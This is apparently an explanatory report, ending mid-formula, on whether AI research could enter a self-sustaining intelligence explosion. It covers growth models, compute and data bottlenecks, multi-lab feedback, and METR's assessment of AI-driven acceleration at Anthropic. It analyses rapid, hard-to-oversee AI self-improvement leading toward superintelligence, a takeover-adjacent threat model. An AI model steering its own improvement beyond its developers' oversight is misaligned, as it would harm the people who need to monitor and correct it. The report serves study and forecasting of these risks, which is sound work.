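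With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the denominator is 1 + 0.5t. After two years, efficiency has quadrupled but its growth rate has halved. The hundredfold gain takes 18 years, compared with 4.6 if λ and β were equal. Moderate changes in the two exponents therefore determine whether full automation leads to an explosion or a long slowdown.

Ord points out that this model describes efficiency, or the amount of AI labor, rather than machines becoming more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more.

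### What past research suggests about r

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9, all high enough to imply an intelligence explosion.

The 90% ranges for the three subfields are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only one lies entirely above 1. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate from these averages that if the first doubling of efficiency after full automation took four and a half months, each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. Progress would then be ten times faster after about 17 months. They assume that r stays the same and that no other bottleneck appears.

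The average λ of 1.40 is suspicious because λ is at most 1 in Jones's equation, since extra researchers duplicate some of one another's work. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The estimate probably includes the effects of something else that was growing at the same time as the number of researchers. If λ were 1 and r stayed at its average of about 1.39, β would be 0.72, and the tenfold acceleration would take about six months longer. But if r is also overestimated, there might be no acceleration at all.

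Chan and colleagues warn that growth in compute probably makes the estimates of r too high for a period when the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The data come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, and some software improvements help mainly in large training runs.

Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only pretraining, so they leave out improvements in post-training and harnesses. They also treat better AI as if it were only a larger amount of the same AI.

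Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the people who had published in each subfield. If many of the useful ideas came from neighboring fields that grew at a different rate, their estimate of r would be too high or too low. Economists have mostly checked the equation against industries that grow by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether it still works when a workforce multiplies a hundredfold.

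### How strong the loop is now

These calculations begin after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the work. The nine economists look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labor or training compute. They conclude that it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

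- the returns to research effort, where effort includes compute for experiments as well as labor
- the increase in research effort that comes from a more capable model
- the increase in capability that comes from more efficient software

One estimate of the returns to research effort is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives returns of about 1.

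The Epoch Capabilities Index measures a model's capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of training raises that score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the amount of effective research, which means about 15% more research for each point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

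There is almost no direct evidence on that percentage, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but even if it is right, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

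Naam uses the same model and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He writes that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself", and even stronger to run away. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has. He also says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The two conclusions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the result is very sensitive to its inputs, including how much AI helps. Technical workers in a METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A gain of 1.4 times over the same 16 points is only about 2% per point, which makes the loop about seven times too weak to sustain itself and falls within Naam's range.

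Another input to the formula is how fast software has been improving. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate of three. Estimates that cover the whole development process, including post-training, range from 3.5 to ten. The results below use each of these estimates in the formula, with research effort tripling every year. The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1.

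| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to research effort | Loop strength if AI makes research 4 times as productive | Loop strength if AI makes research 1.4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.29 |

The lowest result is one-twentieth of the threshold, and the highest is above it. Neither requires a mistake in the economics. The highest result requires the highest estimates of both inputs, and each estimate has a known weakness. The fourfold figure is self-reported and applies to people's own tasks, which are only part of what research requires. The tenfold figure covers more than training efficiency, but the formula treats all of it as training efficiency.

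Research effort may also be growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort now more than triples each year and efficiency still triples, the returns have fallen below 1.

The gain per point could also have changed over the 16 points, which an average would not show. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues cite the same paper to argue that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, while Naam cites it to argue that they are far from it. According to Salvaggio, METR has since estimated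 that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, mostly because of AI assistance.

Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR. In a note published by METR, they call their calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also co-wrote the estimates of r and the main study of compute bottlenecks, so the three pieces of work don't come from independent groups.

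### Whether researchers can replace chips

The growth model assumes that a bigger workforce can always do more research, even if it has no more chips for experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips and researchers matter equally to a laboratory, and it gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 2, the researchers can partly make up for the missing chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully, and effective research rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, effective research doesn't quite double. Even an infinite workforce could only double it, because the supply of chips would limit how many ideas the researchers could test.

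Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, as before. If σ is below 1, the growing workforce eventually makes no difference, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

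When σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is compute's share of the research and 1 − γ is labor's. If Ho and Whitfill's average values applied to labor and compute together, compute's share would have to be below about 28% to meet this condition.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labor and compute are good substitutes and an explosion remains possible.

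They then repeated the estimate, replacing the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. They made this change because researchers may learn little from a small experiment about how an idea will work in a huge model. As the largest models grew enormously, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Yet companies kept shifting their spending from people to compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

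The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the companies don't publish most of the figures. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

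The two versions differ mostly on whether experiments must grow with the models. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws are a reason to think they needn't, since researchers can often predict a large model's loss from small ones. If a company could trust experiments a thousandth of full size, it could run a thousand times as many. That would be a large one-time gain. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small experiments, or find improvements that need no experiments.

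More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself. A new method that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed to train the full-sized model. The company can then train a more capable model on the same chips, but an experiment at that scale still takes the same share of those chips.

Fixed compute could also limit how useful new ideas are. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by training compute, after which progress stops until someone adds chips. This is a serious possibility because many past improvements depended on large training runs. But companies looked for ideas that worked at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If chips became scarce, they or their AI systems might look for methods suited to smaller runs, as university laboratories already do.

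A shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily last. Better AI can earn more revenue, which buys more chips, which help to build better AI. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, extends the argument to technologies outside AI and to the production of goods and services. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of these loops add up, so if software alone supplies 0.56 of the strength needed, the economic loops have to supply the other 0.44. Nobody has reliable estimates of how strong the economic loops are. An acceleration that had to wait for new chips would also be much slower than one driven by software.

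### Data and the tasks AI can't do

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Models can generate some of their own data through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but this works better for AI research than for biology, where feedback comes from slow and noisy experiments.

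How much this matters depends partly on where past gains came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most of what looks like better algorithms is better data. Some improvements to data, such as filtering bad text out of a pretraining collection, can probably happen only once. Reinforcement learning environments seem easier to keep improving, and AI systems could help build them.

Tasks that AI can't do might stop the loop even if it does everything else very well. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process a hundred times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it can, then slows down when the remaining parts use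 most of the compute. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can be improved. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues shows a similar pattern on a small scale. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but the gains nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but spending more on them kept producing gains for longer. If this holds more generally, λ is low for additional copies of the same model, and the enormous AI workforces in the explosion scenarios would contribute much less than one would expect from their size. The loop would then depend on making the models better at research.

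The remaining human tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if AI takes them over quickly enough. Chan and colleagues report that in a formal model by Davidson and colleagues, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research causes explosive growth despite these bottlenecks. This result shows that an explosion is possible in principle. The speed required in practice depends on which tasks turn out to be hard to automate, and there is little evidence on that.

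### How fast the loop can turn

In the growth model with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the denominator 1 − 0.5t reaches zero after two years, so efficiency becomes infinite at that point, a vertical asymptote on a graph. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. He found that the asymptote depends on the unrealistic assumption that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one.

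In reality, gains arrive in steps because training a successor takes time. Suppose the improvements in the same example take effect only once every three months. After two years, when the original equation gives infinite efficiency, efficiency has risen about 18-fold. After three years, it has risen about 1,700-fold. Growth keeps accelerating, but efficiency never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that efficiency can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many turns of the loop fit into a finite time. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough for the total to stay finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a suitable case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so all the doublings together take four years.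 If the turns instead took one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote, no matter how much each turn achieved.

The second half of the rule is easy to meet. If the generation time shrinks quickly enough, the gains can get smaller with each generation, as long as their total grows without limit. Shortening each generation therefore matters much more for reaching an asymptote than increasing its gain.

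Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developers can revise a harness in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient training shortens a run, and that companies can repeatedly improve an existing model through post-training instead of starting again, but they say it is unclear how far these workarounds can go.

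The more realistic form of an explosion is therefore growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. The original equation cannot produce this, because any exponent above 1 leads to an asymptote. But if each AI researcher's contribution grew slightly with the size of the workforce, for instance in proportion to its logarithm, progress would follow dA/dt = kA log A. Efficiency would then grow as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but always finite.

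If a company's models improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, growth would be speeding up, but not necessarily heading for an asymptote. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about what comes later. He suggests that companies report their generation times. He doesn't find his result very reassuring, because a steady tenfold speed-up, without explosive growth, would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

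A related model, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. The model's reproduction number compares how much an improvement in AI helps to produce further improvements with how much harder those have become to find. A small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

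The length of the cycle limits how fast an extra gain can grow, however many researchers a company has. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain would take at least ten months to double. Adding chips or staff speeds up progress but doesn't necessarily change the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop sustains itself, and a loop that has only just passed the threshold may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

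In Burtsev's model, a self-sustaining period ends when a paradigm nears its limit, because further gains become so difficult that the reproduction number falls back below 1. A new paradigm can raise the number again, so AI might go through several bursts of rapid progress. This fits the view that language models will reach a limit but will help find their replacement.

### A loop that runs through many organisations

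Most of these models treat AI research as if one organisation did all of it. Burtsev also considers several organisations that learn from one another, and finds that the field as a whole can sustain acceleration even when no single organisation could do so alone.

Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. If a laboratory worked alone, a gain of 1 would be followed by gains of 0.7 and then 0.49, and the effect would die out. With both laboratories, a gain of 1 at either one leads to a combined gain of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after that. The gains keep growing because some of each laboratory's discoveries come back to it after the other has built on them.

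Burtsev simulated three ways of organising the field. In the first, three laboratories keep most of their discoveries to themselves, and the best of them can just sustain its own progress. In the second, none of the three laboratories could sustain its progress alone, but they share a great deal. In the third, rival blocs put more effort into research but learn from one another more slowly. The sharing laboratories took 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for the secretive ones and about 4.5 for the rival blocs. The sharing laboratories used a third less research effort than the blocs, although the blocs reached AGI first. Burtsev chose the input values to illustrate the mechanism, so the order of the results is more informative than the dates, and even the order could change with other values.

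The mechanism complicates the argument that a company's need for outside ideas would slow its progress. Once the outsiders automate their research too, their ideas arrive faster, and the company's dependence on them becomes part of the loop. A measurement from inside one company, such as the 9% calculated from Anthropic's figures, could then understate the feedback across the field.

Whether AI research has one mainstream approach also matters in practice, because companies that all train language models can use one another's discoveries almost unchanged. A better way to pretrain a transformer is much less useful to a laboratory that has abandoned pretraining, as David Silver's has. If the transfer between the two laboratories in the example fell from 0.4 to 0.2, each unit of gain would produce only 0.9 units in the next cycle, and the acceleration would fade. A field with many incompatible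 methods might therefore be less prone to an intelligence explosion than one with a single shared method, though it would have more alternatives if one method reached its limit. General tools are an exception, since a coding agent that speeds up experiments is useful to a laboratory whatever kind of AI it is building.

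## What AI already contributes to AI research

How close the self-improvement loop is to sustaining itself depends partly on how much AI already helps its developers. In 2026 the leading companies published a growing number of figures on this. Most count activity, such as the share of code that AI writes, while others measure what AI agents can do without help. Faster progress in the models themselves matters most for an intelligence explosion, and the most detailed outside evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

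### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic approved for use in January 2025, but over 80% by May 2026. They also cite a closer measure of research automation, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

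Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and to varying degrees in technical design and in coming up with research ideas. OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up computing bills of up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

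None of these figures directly shows how much faster AI makes research. If the 26% of Anthropic's work that AI does almost alone now took people no time, and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what the agents produce. In the August 2026 report that credited Claude with a "large majority" of the company's merged code, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

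The volume of code is even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this probably means coding agents alone have made them more than twice as productive. A simple example shows the appeal of this inference. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even instantaneous coding could then only double their research, and the code they needed would only double too. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers are using code in place of other work, for instance by running an experiment they would once have argued about. If research grows with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code yields about 2.8 times the research.

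Kwa assumed that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. METR's *Notes* summarise a test in which the maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. In a reply to Kwa on LessWrong, one reader reports testing more product ideas than before, and more cheaply, but finding good ones about as often. If research at Anthropic were like that, its code could grow eightfold with little effect on progress.

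Speeding up one part of AI development may speed up the whole only slightly. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes an example from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaEvolve system made one of the central calculations in training Gemini 23% faster. Total training time fell by 1%, which implies that this calculation had taken up only about a twentieth of it. OpenAI writes of its own figures that research has many possible bottlenecks and that the overall pace probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments.

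Another approach is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. Respondents estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The trend is plausible, but people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

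METR ran a controlled experiment with experienced open-source developers in the first half of 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by 20%. It started a second experiment that August with newer tools and more developers, but concluded that the results were unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They were probably among those who gained most from it, so their absence would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who applied. And when a developer runs several agents at once, the time spent on each task can't be measured exactly. The 20% figure is now out of date, but no equally careful measurement has replaced it.

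### What agents can do without help

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR estimates the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A stricter version requires success 80% of the time. In METR's original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled about every four months.

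In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people much longer, and some that have no clear right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure. One reason is that a test needs tasks the best models still fail, and timing people on work that takes weeks is slow and costly.

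Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Designing a test is a small part of AI research, and it requires deciding what is worth measuring. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So far, AI systems have improved themselves most convincingly where a program can check the result.

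OpenAI's records from its own staff reflect ordinary research more closely than any benchmark does. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. An average across such different kinds of work doesn't show where people are still indispensable.

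A 46% success rate is more useful if failures are easy to recognise. If a test catches every failure and the attempts are independent, an agent would succeed at least once in two attempts 71% of the time, and in five attempts 95% of the time. Without such a test, a person has to review every attempt. Repetition also helps much less if the agent keeps failing for the same reason.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal data with benchmark predictions. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon predicted from a model's benchmark scores is 33 times what OpenAI measured in real work and 41 times what Google measured. He estimates that benchmarks would have predicted a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes. Agents can complete almost half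 of their two-to-four-hour tasks and still be dependable only on very short ones.

The comparison has weaknesses on both sides. Naam converted scores on a general capability index into time horizons, so the long horizons are his projections, not METR's measurements. Some of the real tasks may have been vague or impossible. And if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate can stay flat. But the difference is so large that a long benchmark horizon is poor evidence that a company can leave an agent alone with a project of the same length.

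AI systems show some signs of ability beyond well-defined tasks. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. In some situations, AI systems are also better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

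METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. METR considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, partly because it did so well at a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR drafted its summary of the findings, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

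### Whether Anthropic's models are improving faster

An agent can be very capable without speeding up research much, for example if researchers are waiting for chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the speed of research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models.

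METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the best scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

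The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. When a new model solves ten tasks that no earlier model could, its score should rise a lot if those tasks are much harder than the rest, but only a little if they are slightly harder. Different assumptions give results between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

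The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

However, adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The public models alone are consistent with a single jump in the spring of 2026 followed by a return to the old pace, but the unreleased ones make a lasting change more likely.

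METR also considered evidence that readers can't see. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Few people had predicted such a large speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

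Progress could have accelerated for reasons other than AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 by that estimate.

METR thinks other causes probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff differed on how much of the change came from AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

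A better training method could also speed up progress without automated researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, which it attributes to reasoning models. This is a serious alternative explanation for only part of METR's result, because companies began to release reasoning models in 2024 and METR's baseline period includes more than a year of them. Growing use of reinforcement learning could still have raised the pace again after October 2025.

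Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information. It redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but most of the analysis behind that finding is also secret.

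METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR's willingness to criticise the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the division.

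Anthropic's planned share sale gave it a reason to want its progress to look fast, but its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which gave it a reason to report a speedup of less than two times. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI did not yet speed up research by that much. The central estimate in the private version was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

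### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the researchers are now working about ten times as fast, though each step in her calculation adds an assumption. Although she works at METR, she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

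Cotra starts from METR's judgment that the rate of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. She treats a model's ability as depending on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the percentage growth rates of the two roughly add. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

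Next, she assumes that better algorithms depend equally on researchers' labor and compute for experiments. In her simple formula, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, making the rate 2 to 3 times higher takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary gain from AI may be about tenfold after several months, though she says a much higher or lower figure is also plausible.

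Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The figures below use her method up to the last step, assuming that algorithms previously supplied half of all progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Pace of overall progress compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Researchers' labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
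| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

All four starting points come from METR's analysis. The estimate that includes every developer's models implies that AI has roughly tripled researchers' labor, not far above what people report in surveys. At the highest estimate, Anthropic's researchers would already be more than twenty times as productive.

The square root formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. With σ at 2, labor would have to grow only about 3 to 6 times. With σ at 0.5, extra labor could at most double algorithmic progress, so AI labor could not have produced the 2.5-fold or threefold rise.

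METR's result, if it is right, is therefore some evidence against a severe shortage of compute for experiments. But METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, not in compute for experiments. If Anthropic also increased its compute for experiments unusually quickly, the additional chips explain part of the result.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, so that people read, think, talk and write ten times as fast. This is different from each researcher having the output of a team of ten. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain similarly, as one where a company would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. In April 2026 Redwood Research considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

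In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra notes that this fits her estimate well, but the agreement is weak support for it. Staff voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. They may also have been thinking of the tasks for which they use AI most, while Cotra's figure covers everything they do.

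### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI were making research much faster in general, public records should show new discoveries coming faster. In August 2026, METR checked whether the pace of discovery had changed around the start of the year in security, mathematics and optimisation (the search for more efficient programs). It used AI agents to collect the data and warned that the data probably still contained some mistakes.

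The clearest change was in computer security. People reported 9 vulnerabilities in the data transfer program cURL in all of 2025, and 36 in 2026 by late June. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. But the number of discoveries can grow faster than their importance. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities linked to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used has also grown much more slowly than the total, although attacks can come years after a discovery.

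METR thought mathematics had probably accelerated too. The number of new papers in combinatorics almost doubled between January and July, from 377 a month to 743, though this count doesn't measure their quality. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. The much more important results of the autumn, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, make the acceleration far clearer than it was in August.

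Optimisation is the closest of the three to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series it studied. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and none of its measured gains came from AI. In the nanoGPT speedrun, programmers and their tools have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI make up a fairly small part of this. AI has since transformed one of the seven series, the theoretical speed limit for multiplying large matrices, but it did so with a mathematical proof that doesn't by itself make training a language model cheaper.

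METR was puzzled, since AI had done well on individual optimisation problems. It suggests several possible explanations, including that companies have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on these contests, and that AI is better at some kinds of discovery than others. Companies also have good reasons to keep a more efficient training method secret. Anthropic limits how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models, so outsiders don't always get the same help as its staff.

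The slow public record and the fast internal one can therefore both be accurate. But the nanoGPT contest costs little to enter and has an exact score, so a few people with good agents should be able to make progress. If language models were already excellent at improving training methods, they would probably have dominated it by August. They had not, which is a reason to be cautious about the higher rows of the table, though only for the models that were public at the time.

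### What a doubling implies for the loop

A self-improvement loop can double the pace of progress without sustaining itself. Suppose every improvement leads to further improvements worth half as much. An initial gain of 1 then leads to gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for a total of 2. If people keep supplying new chips and staff at the same rate as before, progress settles at twice its old speed, but it would fade if they stopped.

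More generally, if each gain leads to further gains worth a fraction s of the original, the total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

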